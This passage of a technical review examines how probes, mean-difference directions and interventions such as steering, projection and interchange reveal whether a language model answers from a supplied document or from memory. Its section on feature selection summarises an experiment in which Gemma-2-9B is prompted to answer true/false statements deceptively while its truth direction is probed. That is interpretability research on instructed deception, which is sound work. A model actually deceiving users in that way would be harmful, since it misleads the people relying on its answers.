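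They used the first token of the prompt as a control, and the probe performed at chance there. No later word can influence that token's vector, so this shows only that the first token doesn't predict the label. The probe could still be detecting how familiar the subject is, which a model often can't represent until it has processed the whole name. This is a real concern because in all four models, the subjects of memory answers occurred more often in a large training corpus than the subjects of context answers. A probe at the end of the subject's name in the false statement, just before the planted object, would have been a stronger control.

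In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) examined at which layers probes can detect a knowledge conflict and the model's choice between its memory and the passage. They trained logistic probes at the last token of the prompt and tested them on questions not used in training. To detect conflict, they compared passages that supported the model's memory with passages that contradicted it. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. It then declined slightly in the residual stream and more sharply in the outputs of the MLP and attention layers. A follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), takes the decline to mean that later components add no further conflict signal.

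Zhao and colleagues trained a second probe on only the contradicting passages to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. This probe peaked at layers 16 to 17, a few layers after the conflict probe, and they suggest that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. The order of the peaks is weak evidence for this, because the two probes have different labels and training examples, and a model may compute something several layers before a linear probe can read it. The conflict probe might also respond to a swapped name that doesn't fit its passage, whether or not the name contradicts what the model has memorized. Swapping names in passages about facts the model hasn't memorized would test this.

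When the model answered from the passage, the residual stream's size was also more concentrated in a few coordinates, from layer 20 to layer 30 in Llama-3-8B and from layer 17 onward in Llama-2-7B. The overall length of the vectors did not differ significantly between the two groups of answers, and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers did not show this pattern.

### Probes trained without contradictions

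AttriWiki avoids contradictions by withholding names that a model knows and showing it names that it doesn't. Brink, Boer and Ulmer describe the dataset in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to three names from each passage. When they showed the model a chosen name, they removed a different one from the passage, so that both kinds of passage were missing a name. GPT-4o-mini then added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the chosen name. The datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B contain between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each, and no Wikipedia article appears in both the training and the test data.

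The simplest probe was a logistic regression on the final layer. The others learned a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer and used the weighted average $\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell$. The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores over the three models.

| Probe | At the first answer token | At the last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, final layer | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Logistic, weighted layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
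| Small neural network, weighted layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers given only the text averaged 0.66, so the wording of the passages can't account for most of these scores. The neural network scored about one point higher than the logistic probe, which suggests that most of the readable information is linear. At the first answer token, the logistic probe gave the most weight to layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. At the end of the name, it gave the most weight to layers 14, 14 and 18, respectively.

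Without further training, the weighted logistic probe reached an accuracy of 0.92 to nearly 1.00 on SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, and 0.96 to nearly 1.00 on WebQuestions, where there is no passage. These scores are limited evidence that the probe detects the source of an answer. Every SQuAD example in the test was contextual and every WebQuestions example parametric, so a classifier that only detected whether there was a passage would have been right every time.

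Brink and colleagues tested whether the probe was just detecting the presence of a passage by pairing questions that the model could answer from memory with random passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as parametric, so it wasn't just detecting a passage. They also used unrelated passages that contained the answer word for word. In this test on Llama, the logistic probe's accuracy fell to 0.724, and the neural network's fell to 0.541, close to guessing. Both probes had therefore relied partly on whether the answer repeated a word from the passage, and the neural network had done so much more heavily.

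Repetition is an obvious clue to an answer's source in AttriWiki, because a contextual answer is always a name in the passage and a parametric answer is a name that has been removed from it. The model has usually begun to write the name by the first answer token, so attention can compare it with the passage. This may also help explain why the probes scored highest at the end of the name.

The probe also transferred to the conflict prompts of Tighidet and colleagues, with a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the older probe, which was trained on such prompts. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is preferable. But the difference in training data may not explain the improvement, because their probe uses the first answer token and combines all layers, while the older probe uses the last prompt token and a single layer. Transfer also depended on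 the subject. On questions about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, the new probe scored only 0.37 on Mistral, and on Qwen it scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the older probe.

They then tested whether a model makes more mistakes when it seems to use the wrong source. They paired SQuAD questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and left the other questions with their original passages. The error rate was up to about 70% higher in relative terms when the model needed memory but the probe indicated context, and about 30% higher when it needed the passage but the probe indicated memory. The probe's output is therefore related to errors, though many answers were wrong even when it indicated the right source. This doesn't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, since a hard question could produce both a wrong answer and an unusual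 activation.

### Why these probes succeed where output signals failed

The citation tests and AttriWiki differ in both what the detector reads and what the prompts contain, and neither study varied one while holding the other fixed.

A probe should find more information about the source in hidden states than in output distributions, because the output distribution can't contain any that the final vector lacks, and earlier vectors may contain information that later layers discard. On AttriWiki, the logistic probe's macro-F1 was 5 to 9 points higher with the weighted layers than with the final layer alone. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when predicting whether an answer was correct. It converted each layer's activations into a distribution over next tokens, and features from the intermediate layers predicted correctness better than features from the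 last layer.

The prompts probably matter as much. An AttriWiki prompt gives the model only one source, so a probe can identify the source the model used by detecting which one was available. In the citation tests, every prompt contained a passage with a value for the disputed number, and the model had often memorized a different value. In those cases both sources were available, so a probe couldn't identify the one the model used by detecting availability.

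The conflict prompts are the fairest comparison, because they also give the model two sources. The probes do worse on them than on AttriWiki, but still well above chance. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in suggesting that any detector reading the model's state with the documents present measures the wrong thing. The AttriWiki probe may partly be detecting repetition here too, since "Tokyo" is in the prompt and "Paris" isn't. The probe of Tighidet and colleagues reads the activations before the model has answered, so it can't use that clue, although it could use the familiarity of the subject. To settle the matter, one could train a hidden-state probe on the labels from the citation tests and evaluate it only on claims for which the model also remembered the true value.

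When the document conflicts with the model's memory, one can usually identify the source without a probe by checking whether the answer matches the document. A probe would be most useful when the two agree, but researchers have no labels for those cases. Brink and colleagues ran their probe on SQuAD questions that the model could answer from either source, and it classified 87.1% of the answers as contextual. Without labels, the test can't establish whether that figure is correct. They argue that the result shows the probe isn't just detecting whether the model has stored the fact. That seems right, but a probe that detected whether the passage contained the answer would give much the same result.

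Balanced test data also make a probe look more useful than it would be in deployment. Suppose a probe flagged 90% of memory answers and wrongly flagged 10% of context answers. If 8% of answers came from memory, roughly the rate for Qwen2.5-7B's claims in the citation tests, only 44% of the flagged answers would be from memory.

### Other information in the same activations

A source probe might also be detecting how likely the answer is to be correct. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states at the first answer token, with no document in the prompt, to predict whether six models had answered correctly. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.57 to 0.74 for always guessing the more common outcome. In a conflict prompt, an answer taken from the document is usually false and an answer from memory is usually true, so a correctness probe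 could partly separate the two sources. Liu and colleagues also use a score designed to measure how much the MLP layers contribute to an answer as a sign of reliance on memory. This score predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, but it was close to chance on multiple-choice questions.

Activations can also show when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger replaced the names of 16,000 historical figures with invented aliases and divided the figures into six groups. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about each group in turn. They then asked the model what each alias meant, using a question format it hadn't seen in fine-tuning, and averaged the activations for each group. The six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane.

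Logistic probes distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy when the aliases were random strings, and about 80% when they were ordinary phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse". None of the people in the test had appeared in the probes' training data. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. The groups' average activations were in perfect order along the mean-difference axis, but the individual activations overlapped heavily. The logistic direction separated them visibly better. The information lay in directions with little overall variance, where rescaling by the inverse covariance should help.

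When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, that group's average moved to the most recent end of the line. But recency seems to be only part of the explanation. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the model had seen the first and last groups equally recently, yet a newly fitted probe could still distinguish them with about 63% accuracy.

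They also checked whether the probes were only detecting the model's confidence or the size of its activations. They balanced the early and late groups on six statistics of the activations and, separately, on seven statistics of the output scores, including entropy. At eight of the last ten token positions, balancing reduced accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. The same test would be valuable for source probes, because a model's confidence is hard to separate from its use of memory.

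These probes distinguish between different memories, not between memory and context. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also took a model that had learned two groups of aliases in sequence and fine-tuned it to say which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning, so a model can learn to use information about when it learned something. They do not claim that models use this information when answering ordinary questions.

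## Why a single mean direction can miss what the model uses

A mean-difference direction summarises hundreds of runs in one vector. It keeps whatever differs between the average context answer and the average memory answer, whether or not the model uses it, and it loses whatever averages out. Suppose the runs cover several relations, such as capitals and authors, and let $\mu_{C,r}$ and $\mu_{M,r}$ be the average activations on relation $r$ for answers from context and from memory. Then

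$$d = \sum_r P(r \mid C)\,(\mu_{C,r} - \mu_{M,r}) \;+\; \sum_r \big[P(r \mid C) - P(r \mid M)\big]\,\mu_{M,r}.$$

The left-hand sum is a weighted average of the source differences within each relation. The right-hand sum is zero if both groups contain the same mix of relations. Otherwise, it adds a difference between kinds of question that is unrelated to the source. Balancing the relations removes that term, but the source differences can still cancel each other.

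### Effects that cancel across question types

Here is an invented example. One coordinate of the residual stream determines the source, but its sign depends on the type of question.

| Question type (invented) | Answer from context | Answer from memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Author | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled difference is 0, so the mean-difference direction has no component along this coordinate, even though the coordinate has a causal effect on the answer. On a capital question that the model answered from memory, changing the coordinate from −2 to +2 switches the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo". On an author question, changing it from +2 to −2 switches the answer in the same way. This works because later layers also have access to the question type, so the effect of the sign can depend on it.

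The problem is harder to notice when one type of question outnumbers the other. If capital questions make up 80% of both groups, the pooled difference is $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 4 = 2.4$. A probe on this coordinate classifies 80% of the runs correctly but gets every author question wrong. Steering with this direction moves answers to capital questions towards the document and answers to author questions towards memory.

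Logistic regression also fails when two groups have the same average activation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that in this case no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Rescaling the difference in means by the inverse covariance doesn't help, since $\Sigma^{-1}$ times zero is zero. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used the method from *LEACE* to edit embeddings of chest X-rays so that patients with and without a chest tube had the same average. They could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

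Language models' representations of truth show something close to the sign reversal. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that affirmative statements separate into true and false along one direction, $t_A$, and negated statements along another, $t_N$. The sum of the two gives a general truth direction, and their difference gives a polarity-sensitive direction that sorts affirmative statements correctly but reverses true and false for negated ones. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with about 0.1 for the general direction, which had become dominant by the middle layers. An average pooled over affirmative and negated statements could therefore miss truth at one layer and find it a few layers later.

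*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a reversal closer to the source question. Its "memory" is a store of notes that software copies into the prompt, so it counts as contextual knowledge here. The steering direction was the difference in activations between prompts with and without such notes. Steering with it changed the model's score by −2.30, as intended, when the prompt presented the facts as stored memories, but by +1.02, the opposite of the intended effect, when the prompt presented the same facts as ordinary context.

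Partial reversals also seem common when researchers steer models towards other behaviours. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering vectors moved the average output the intended way for every type of training prompt, but moved 29% to 43% of individual samples the opposite way.

### A correlated difference that hides the causal one

A second invented example has no reversals. Context and memory runs differ on two perpendicular features. The model uses one of them to choose its source, and that feature is higher by 1 in context runs. The other is higher by 6, perhaps because it responds to a document that mentions the subject of the question, but the model makes no use of it. The mean difference is $d = (1, 6)$, with length $\sqrt{37} \approx 6.08$, and its cosines with the two features are

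$$\cos(d, \text{causal}) = \frac{1}{6.08} \approx 0.16, \qquad \cos(d, \text{unused}) = \frac{6}{6.08} \approx 0.99.$$

A researcher who keeps only the feature most aligned with $d$ will pick the unused one. Removing it changes no answers, so the researcher may conclude that the direction has no causal role.

The mean-difference direction $d$ works for average runs but does worse on runs that depart from the average. Suppose the first coordinate measures the causal feature and the second measures a feature that usually accompanies it. If the average memory run is at $(0, 0)$ and the average context run is at $(1, 6)$, swapping their components along $d$ transfers the whole difference, including the 1 on the causal feature. But in a run at $(1, 0)$, which has only the causal feature, removing the component along $d$ leaves 0.97 of that feature in place.

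The inverse covariance gives the unused feature less weight only if that feature is noisy. If it is reliable, a better classifier will rely on it too. Probes and mean differences depend on how activations vary, whereas the effect of a direction depends on what later layers do with it. For a small component along a unit vector $u$, removing it changes an output $f$ by roughly

$$-(u \cdot h)\,(u \cdot \nabla_h f).$$

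The gradient $\nabla_h f$ doesn't appear in the formula for either kind of probe. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) uses a similar argument to explain why a probe's direction should usually differ from the causal one.

One test of this used questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. In Gemma 2 2B, a regression probe recovered the day of the year almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, no more than removing random ones. Removing a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer, trained according to its effect on the model's answers, reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%. The probe may have done well partly because the dates are in the prompt, so activations can carry them without any computation. In an untrained Pythia 1.4B, a probe already reached an $R^2$ of 0.956.

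Fadnavis and colleagues emphasise that the probe and the causal subspace are about 88° apart, as random subspaces would be. This angle is weaker evidence than the removal test because almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions. In the invented example, the mean direction is 81° from the causal feature but still includes all of that feature's average difference.

### An experiment on feature selection

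*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alignment with a probe identifies the features a model uses. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was given true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, in affirmative and negated form. The prompt told the model to answer deceptively, and the model replied "True" or "False".

Tiwari and colleagues used the general truth direction as their probe. They fitted it by regressing layer 20 activations at the last prompt token on each statement's truth and polarity. This gives the same direction as subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, if true and false statements are equally common among both affirmative and negated statements. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

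They then broke the activations into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features in two ways. Let $w$ be the probe's direction, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its activation. The alignment ranking uses $|w \cdot d_i|$. The gradient ranking uses the average size of

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f_i}\big(\text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}\big),$$

which measures how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The rankings had little in common. Their top 100 lists shared 12 features, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

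They tested each set of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream for every feature in the set and counting how often the answer flipped. The shared set contained 16 features that ranked high on both lists. They also trained a mask to choose the features that contribute most to the probe's score, accounting for how strongly each is active. The table averages results over five samples of 600 statements, from two comparisons that had some sets in common.

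| What was removed | Answers flipped, first comparison | Answers flipped, second comparison | Relative change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% | – | – |
| 16 features chosen by the mask | – | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 most aligned features | 6.8% | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | – | 5.4% | 0.06 |
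| 16 random features | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from broken output. The size of the edit doesn't explain them either. Removing the most aligned features took away more of the activation's length than removing the shared features (13.9% versus 5.7%) but flipped only about half as many answers.

Selecting features by gradient alone worked no better than selecting them by alignment, perhaps because gradients describe only the effects of small changes and a feature with a large gradient may rarely be active. The mask used no gradients and flipped more answers than any other 16-feature set, so the probe contained enough information to find causal features when the selection also accounted for how active they were. Tiwari and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to ranking by alignment alone.

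Describing the shared features as recovering two-thirds of the direction's effect is loose, because subtracting a feature removes its whole vector, including the part perpendicular to the probe. In a separate test with larger shared sets, removing 54 features flipped 26.9% of answers, more than removing the whole direction did in the comparison above. Removing 96 features flipped 31%, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The truth direction evidently missed some of what affected the answers.

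Of the 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features made the model less inclined to answer "True" but not more honest. When the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the shared set still flipped more answers than an equal number of features that ranked high only on alignment, but the gap was smaller (12.2% compared with 8.5%).

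The probe was for truth, not the source of an answer, and the experiment covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, so the percentages don't carry over to source directions. Ranking features by their alignment with a source direction could still lead to the same selection mistake.

A sparse autoencoder may also lose much of a source direction. When Tiwari and colleagues used one to study a probe for cheating in code, its reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing features then changed the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but hardly changed them on the original activations. Researchers should therefore check how much of a source direction the autoencoder preserves before interpreting its features.

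### Information that no average contains

In the example with capitals and authors, splitting the data by question type recovers the signal, but only because the researcher knows which split to make. Let $t$ be +1 for capital questions and −1 for author questions, and let $s$ be the source coordinate. Neither $t$ nor $s$ differs on average between context and memory runs, but their product $ts$ is +2 in every context run and −2 in every memory run. If $t$ were an unnamed property of the prompt, no obvious grouping would reveal the source.

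Whether a negated statement is true depends on both the underlying claim and the word "not". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2, one for the truth of the whole statement, one for the truth of the claim without the negation, and one for the negation itself. An MLP layer can compute such a combination and write the result along a new direction, which a mean difference could then find, so a null result at one layer is poor evidence that the information is absent from the model.

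Two groups can also have the same average but differ in spread. A neuron's activation might be 3 in every context run and alternate between 0 and 6 in memory runs. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested for such differences by comparing covariance matrices, using a score that is 0 when the matrices are identical. Between Shakespeare and a very different kind of text, the score was 1.24 for a GPT model and 1.27 for BERT, far higher than for random groupings. This shows that spread can differ between classes of text, but not that the models use the difference.

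A small neural network can learn products and differences in spread, so it is the natural probe to try when a mean-direction probe fails. But it can also learn unwanted clues more thoroughly, as the network trained on AttriWiki did with repeated words.

Causal effects can also depend on combinations of directions. The four directions that Fadnavis and colleagues found for date questions did 59 times as much damage together as expected from their separate effects. Testing them one at a time would have made each seem nearly irrelevant.

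### Averaging over positions, layers and heads

Researchers often average activations over a stretch of text before they compare the groups. If the source changes the activation at one token in twenty by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the average changes by 0.2, while variation at the other nineteen tokens adds noise. Opposite changes at different tokens can cancel completely.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated a mean-difference direction separately from two halves of the data and found that the two estimates agreed less when it averaged over tokens than when it used only the last token. In one model, the cosine between them fell from 0.86 to 0.72 for English text and from 0.71 to 0.40 for Hausa.

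A more basic problem with averaging across heads or layers is that their directions may not be comparable. Each head has its own output matrix, so the same coordinate in two heads' internal vectors can have unrelated effects on the residual stream. Layers share the stream's coordinates, but a model may represent the source along different directions in different layers. Afendulev and colleagues fitted separate directions in the key-value cache for each layer and for the question and the answer, and they caution against treating them as one global source variable.

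Choosing a single position avoids the averaging, but the position with the best probe score may be the wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) showed this in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Huang and Chang fine-tuned the model to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles on a synthetic grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches for the final prediction.

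One experiment used an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. Replacing the middle-layer activation at A in the one-object run with the activation at A from the two-object run changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, although A looked the same in both images. The opposite replacement changed the count from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes recovered the count only weakly from object tokens at these layers.

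In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens no longer affected the prediction. Probes also recovered the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing it changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images. They suggest that attention still carries information from the object tokens to CLS in the middle layers but later stops doing so.

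Some of this is unsurprising, because object tokens cannot affect the CLS token after the last attention layer, however much information they hold. The weak probe scores may also understate what the middle layers contain. The probes had to choose among ten counts and had 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, whereas a replacement needs only enough information to move the prediction between 1 and 2. The information did seem crude. Huang and Chang also copied an image of a rectangle and two squares, keeping only the rectangle. Giving the rectangle's token in the copy its activation from the full image raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

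Researchers usually choose the layer and position where a source probe scores highest. This favours places where the information is easy to read, but the model may have used it earlier or at another token. Patching should therefore also cover layers and positions where the probe did poorly.

### Checks on a fitted direction

The mean direction is still worth computing. In the experiment on truth, removing it flipped more answers than removing any of the 16-feature sets. Shih and colleagues found that directions for a claim's authority had a causal but incomplete effect on source choice, and the cache directions of Afendulev and colleagues nearly determined the model's source report. Mean differences are also more stable than probe weights. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, mean differences computed from the two halves of the English data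 had a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for logistic weights. In most of the failures described here, the direction leaves out part of what the model uses, or a researcher picks the wrong features from it.

The simplest check is to fit the direction separately for each relation and compare the results by cosine. Capital and author directions with a cosine near −1 would reveal the cancellation in the invented example. A cosine near 0 is harder to interpret, because two noisy estimates of the same direction can also be nearly perpendicular. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the cosines between estimates from two halves of the data within each relation. For estimates based on the same number of runs,

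$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

If both relations have a split-half agreement of 0.5, a measured cosine of 0.5 between them is what identical directions would produce.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows why fitting separately can help. It studies a related choice, in which the developer's system prompt and the user give contradictory instructions, for example when one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. On Llama-3.1-8B, a mean difference pooled over conflicts predicted which side the model followed with a balanced accuracy of 0.81, only slightly above the 0.80 of a classifier given just the type of conflict and the prompt's wording. The discriminant direction reached 0.97 and was almost perpendicular to the mean difference (average absolute cosine 0.02).

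One steering direction was the equal-weight average of four logistic directions, each fitted to a different conflict. Adding it raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. A logistic direction fitted to all the conflicts at once was weaker because the conflicts with the largest activation differences dominated it. The discriminant direction separated the four conflicts best but raised the share to only 15.6%. An average can therefore work well if no single group dominates it. However, two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order hardly responded, and the steering results come from one model.

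A similar check works on individual pairs of runs. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference in activation between the context and memory runs of pair $i$. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* averages the cosine between each $\delta_i$ and the mean direction, and finds that agreement among the differences predicts how strongly a vector steers and how many samples it moves the wrong way. In the invented example with 80% capital questions, the average along the source coordinate is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, whereas it would be 1 if all the questions agreed.

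One can also ask how many directions the differences need. The matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, \delta_i^{\top}$$

doesn't let opposite signs cancel. In the balanced invented example, the average of $\delta_i$ is 0 but the entry of $S$ for the source coordinate is 16. If one eigenvector of $S$ accounts for nearly all of it, a single direction may be enough, and several large eigenvalues suggest a subspace. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives an idea of what one direction can lose. In small language models, a single truth axis had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a probe on the full activation. Large eigenvalues can also come from noise or from differences the model doesn't use, so a researcher has to test the extra directions by intervention. Those that Shih and colleagues added to their authority direction strengthened its effect but failed the controls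 for specificity.

The last check is to fit the direction for each head. Because the residual stream is a sum, the mean difference after layer $\ell$ divides exactly into contributions from the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers:

$$d_\ell = \Delta h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{H} \Delta a_{k,r} + \Delta m_k\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average over context runs minus the average over memory runs. If two heads write opposite differences, their sum can be close to zero even though changing either head would affect the answer. Computing each $\Delta a_{k,r}$ by relation also shows whether a head separates the sources on capital questions but not on author questions.

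These contributions suggest which heads to patch, but some heads may matter only as part of a group. Fadnavis and colleagues found that removing any single head did not affect accuracy on date questions, while removing the top ten together lowered it by 17.2 points.

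## Testing a direction by intervening on it

A probe or a mean difference provides a candidate direction. To test whether that direction affects the answer, the researcher has to change the activation along it while the model runs. Let $d$ be the candidate direction at its original length and $u = d/\lVert d\rVert$ the same direction scaled to length 1.

### Steering, projection and interchange

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation $h$:

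$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

If $d$ is a mean difference, adding it with $\alpha = 1$ moves the average activation in memory runs to the average in context runs. If steering changes the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", it shows that the direction can affect the answer. But researchers often need a larger $\alpha$, which may push the activation to values that no prompt produces. In that case, a changed answer doesn't show that the unedited model uses the direction.

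Projecting a direction out removes whatever the activation contains along it:

$$h' = (I - uu^\top)h = h - (u^\top h)\,u.$$

If setting the coordinate $u^\top h$ to 0 changes the answers, the model depended on the information along the direction $u$. If the answers stay the same, the model may still use that direction, because another direction may carry the same information or a later layer may write it again. Zero can also be far outside the coordinate's normal range, for example if the coordinate is about 40 in memory runs and 43 in context runs, so it's safer to set it to the average over all the runs.

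Interchange takes the new value from a matched run. To give a memory run the coordinate of its context counterpart, the researcher computes

$$h'_M = h_M + (u^\top h_C - u^\top h_M)\,u,$$

and does the reverse for the context run. The model itself produced the inserted value, so a change in the answer is evidence that natural variation along the direction contributes to the choice of source.

In this invented example, the memory run is at $(1, 5)$, the context run is at $(3, 2)$, and the direction is $d = (2, 0)$.

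| Edit to the memory run | Result | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with $\alpha = 4$ | (9, 5) | The direction can move the answer |
| Projection | (0, 5) | The model needs the value along the direction |
| Interchange | (3, 5) | Natural variation along the direction contributes |

Interchange stays closest to what the model does unedited, but even here the combination $(3, 5)$ may never occur in a real run.

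### Controls

Any large edit can disturb a model, so a researcher needs to compare an edit along $d$ with edits of a similar size in other directions. The usual control is a random vector with the same length as $d$. This works well for steering but is weak for interchange. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random unit vector captures on average only $1/n$ of the squared length of the difference between two activations. Swapping along it therefore leaves the activation almost unchanged, and nearly any direction along which prompts vary will have a larger effect than this control.

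Shih and colleagues also built controls from the model's own activations. They subtracted one real activation from another, removed the part along the direction under test, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$c = \frac{(I - uu^\top)(h_a - h_b)}{\lVert (I - uu^\top)(h_a - h_b)\rVert}.$$

Covariance-matched directions are controls that reflect how real activations vary. A related control, the matched-spectrum direction, is a random mix of the main directions of variation, weighted toward those along which activations vary more. If swapping along a source direction has no more effect than swapping along these controls, the effect may come from replacing a large part of the activation, whatever that part represents.

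A shuffled-label control assigns the labels at random and repeats the whole fitting procedure. If the resulting directions work as well as the original, the correct labels contributed nothing. Another useful check is to copy a run's own coordinate back into it. This should change nothing, so any change points to a programming error.

### Steering and swapping a claim's authority

Shih and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these methods on source choice by varying the authority of a claim. They describe the grass as "definitely purple" in high-authority prompts and present the same claim as an unverified rumour in low-authority prompts. They count the model as following the document if "purple" gets the highest logit among twelve colours.

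The direction was fitted at the last token of the prompt, using 200 prompts for each level of authority. The document gave the true colour in all of these prompts, so the answer was the same at both levels. The direction was then tested on 400 pairs of prompts in which the document contradicted the model's memory.

Adding the direction at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B with $\alpha = 4$ raised the rate at which the model followed the document on low-authority prompts from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting it with $\alpha = 3$ lowered the rate on high-authority prompts from 0.90 to 0.06. Random vectors of equal length had a smaller effect. The document's colour gained more than any of the other eleven on 76% of examples, so the direction doesn't simply favour one colour.

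These interventions are strong. In a separate run with $\alpha = 3$, steering raised the logit of the document's colour by 5.96 on average and lowered that of the remembered colour by 8.17. Together, changes of this size multiply the odds of the document's colour over the remembered one by more than a million.

Directions fitted to the credibility of the source, the evidence cited or the degree of consensus also steered the model on prompts with the other cues, so the direction wasn't specific to the words "definitely" and "rumor". One exception was changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain", which hardly affected Qwen's answers. The direction fitted to this change also had little steering effect.

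For the interchange test, Shih and colleagues swapped the coordinate between matched prompts at eight layers. In Qwen and Llama these were every second layer from 10 to 24, and in OLMo they were layers at a similar depth. They took the inserted values from unedited runs and recomputed the later activations after each swap. They call the difference between the shares of high- and low-authority prompts on which the model follows the document, $p_H - p_L$, the authority gap, and they measured

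$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L},$$

where $p_{L\leftarrow H}$ is the share on low-authority prompts after they receive the high-authority coordinate, and $p_{H\leftarrow L}$ is the share after the reverse swap.

This measure adds two effects but divides by the gap only once, so a perfect swap scores 200%. Suppose the model follows the document on 90% of high-authority prompts and 14% of low-authority prompts, as in the steering test. A perfect swap would lower the first share by 76 points and raise the second by 76, for a score of $152/76 = 200\%$. A score of 68% means that swaps moved the share by an average of about 26 of the 76 points, or about a third of the full effect.

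| Model | Gap closure (95% interval) | Share of a perfect swap | Effect relative to best covariance-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% (61–75%) | 34% | 7 or 18 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% (48–64%) | 28% | 2.9 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% (25–37%) | 15% | 2.2 times |

The paper gives two incompatible figures for Qwen's margin over its controls. It states a ratio of 18, but its scores of 0.35 for the authority direction and 0.049 for the best covariance-matched control give a ratio of about 7 (a perfect swap scores 1). The direction clearly outperforms its controls at either ratio. The evidence is weaker for the other models, because the effect in Llama was only 1.2 times that of the best matched-spectrum control, and in OLMo it was only marginally larger than that control's.

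So natural variation along the authority direction seems to affect Qwen's choice of source, but most of the effect of authority does not come from this variation. The swaps changed only the last token, so attention heads in later layers can still read the word "rumor" from the document. Other directions at the last token may also carry part of the effect.

### Reusing a direction on another task

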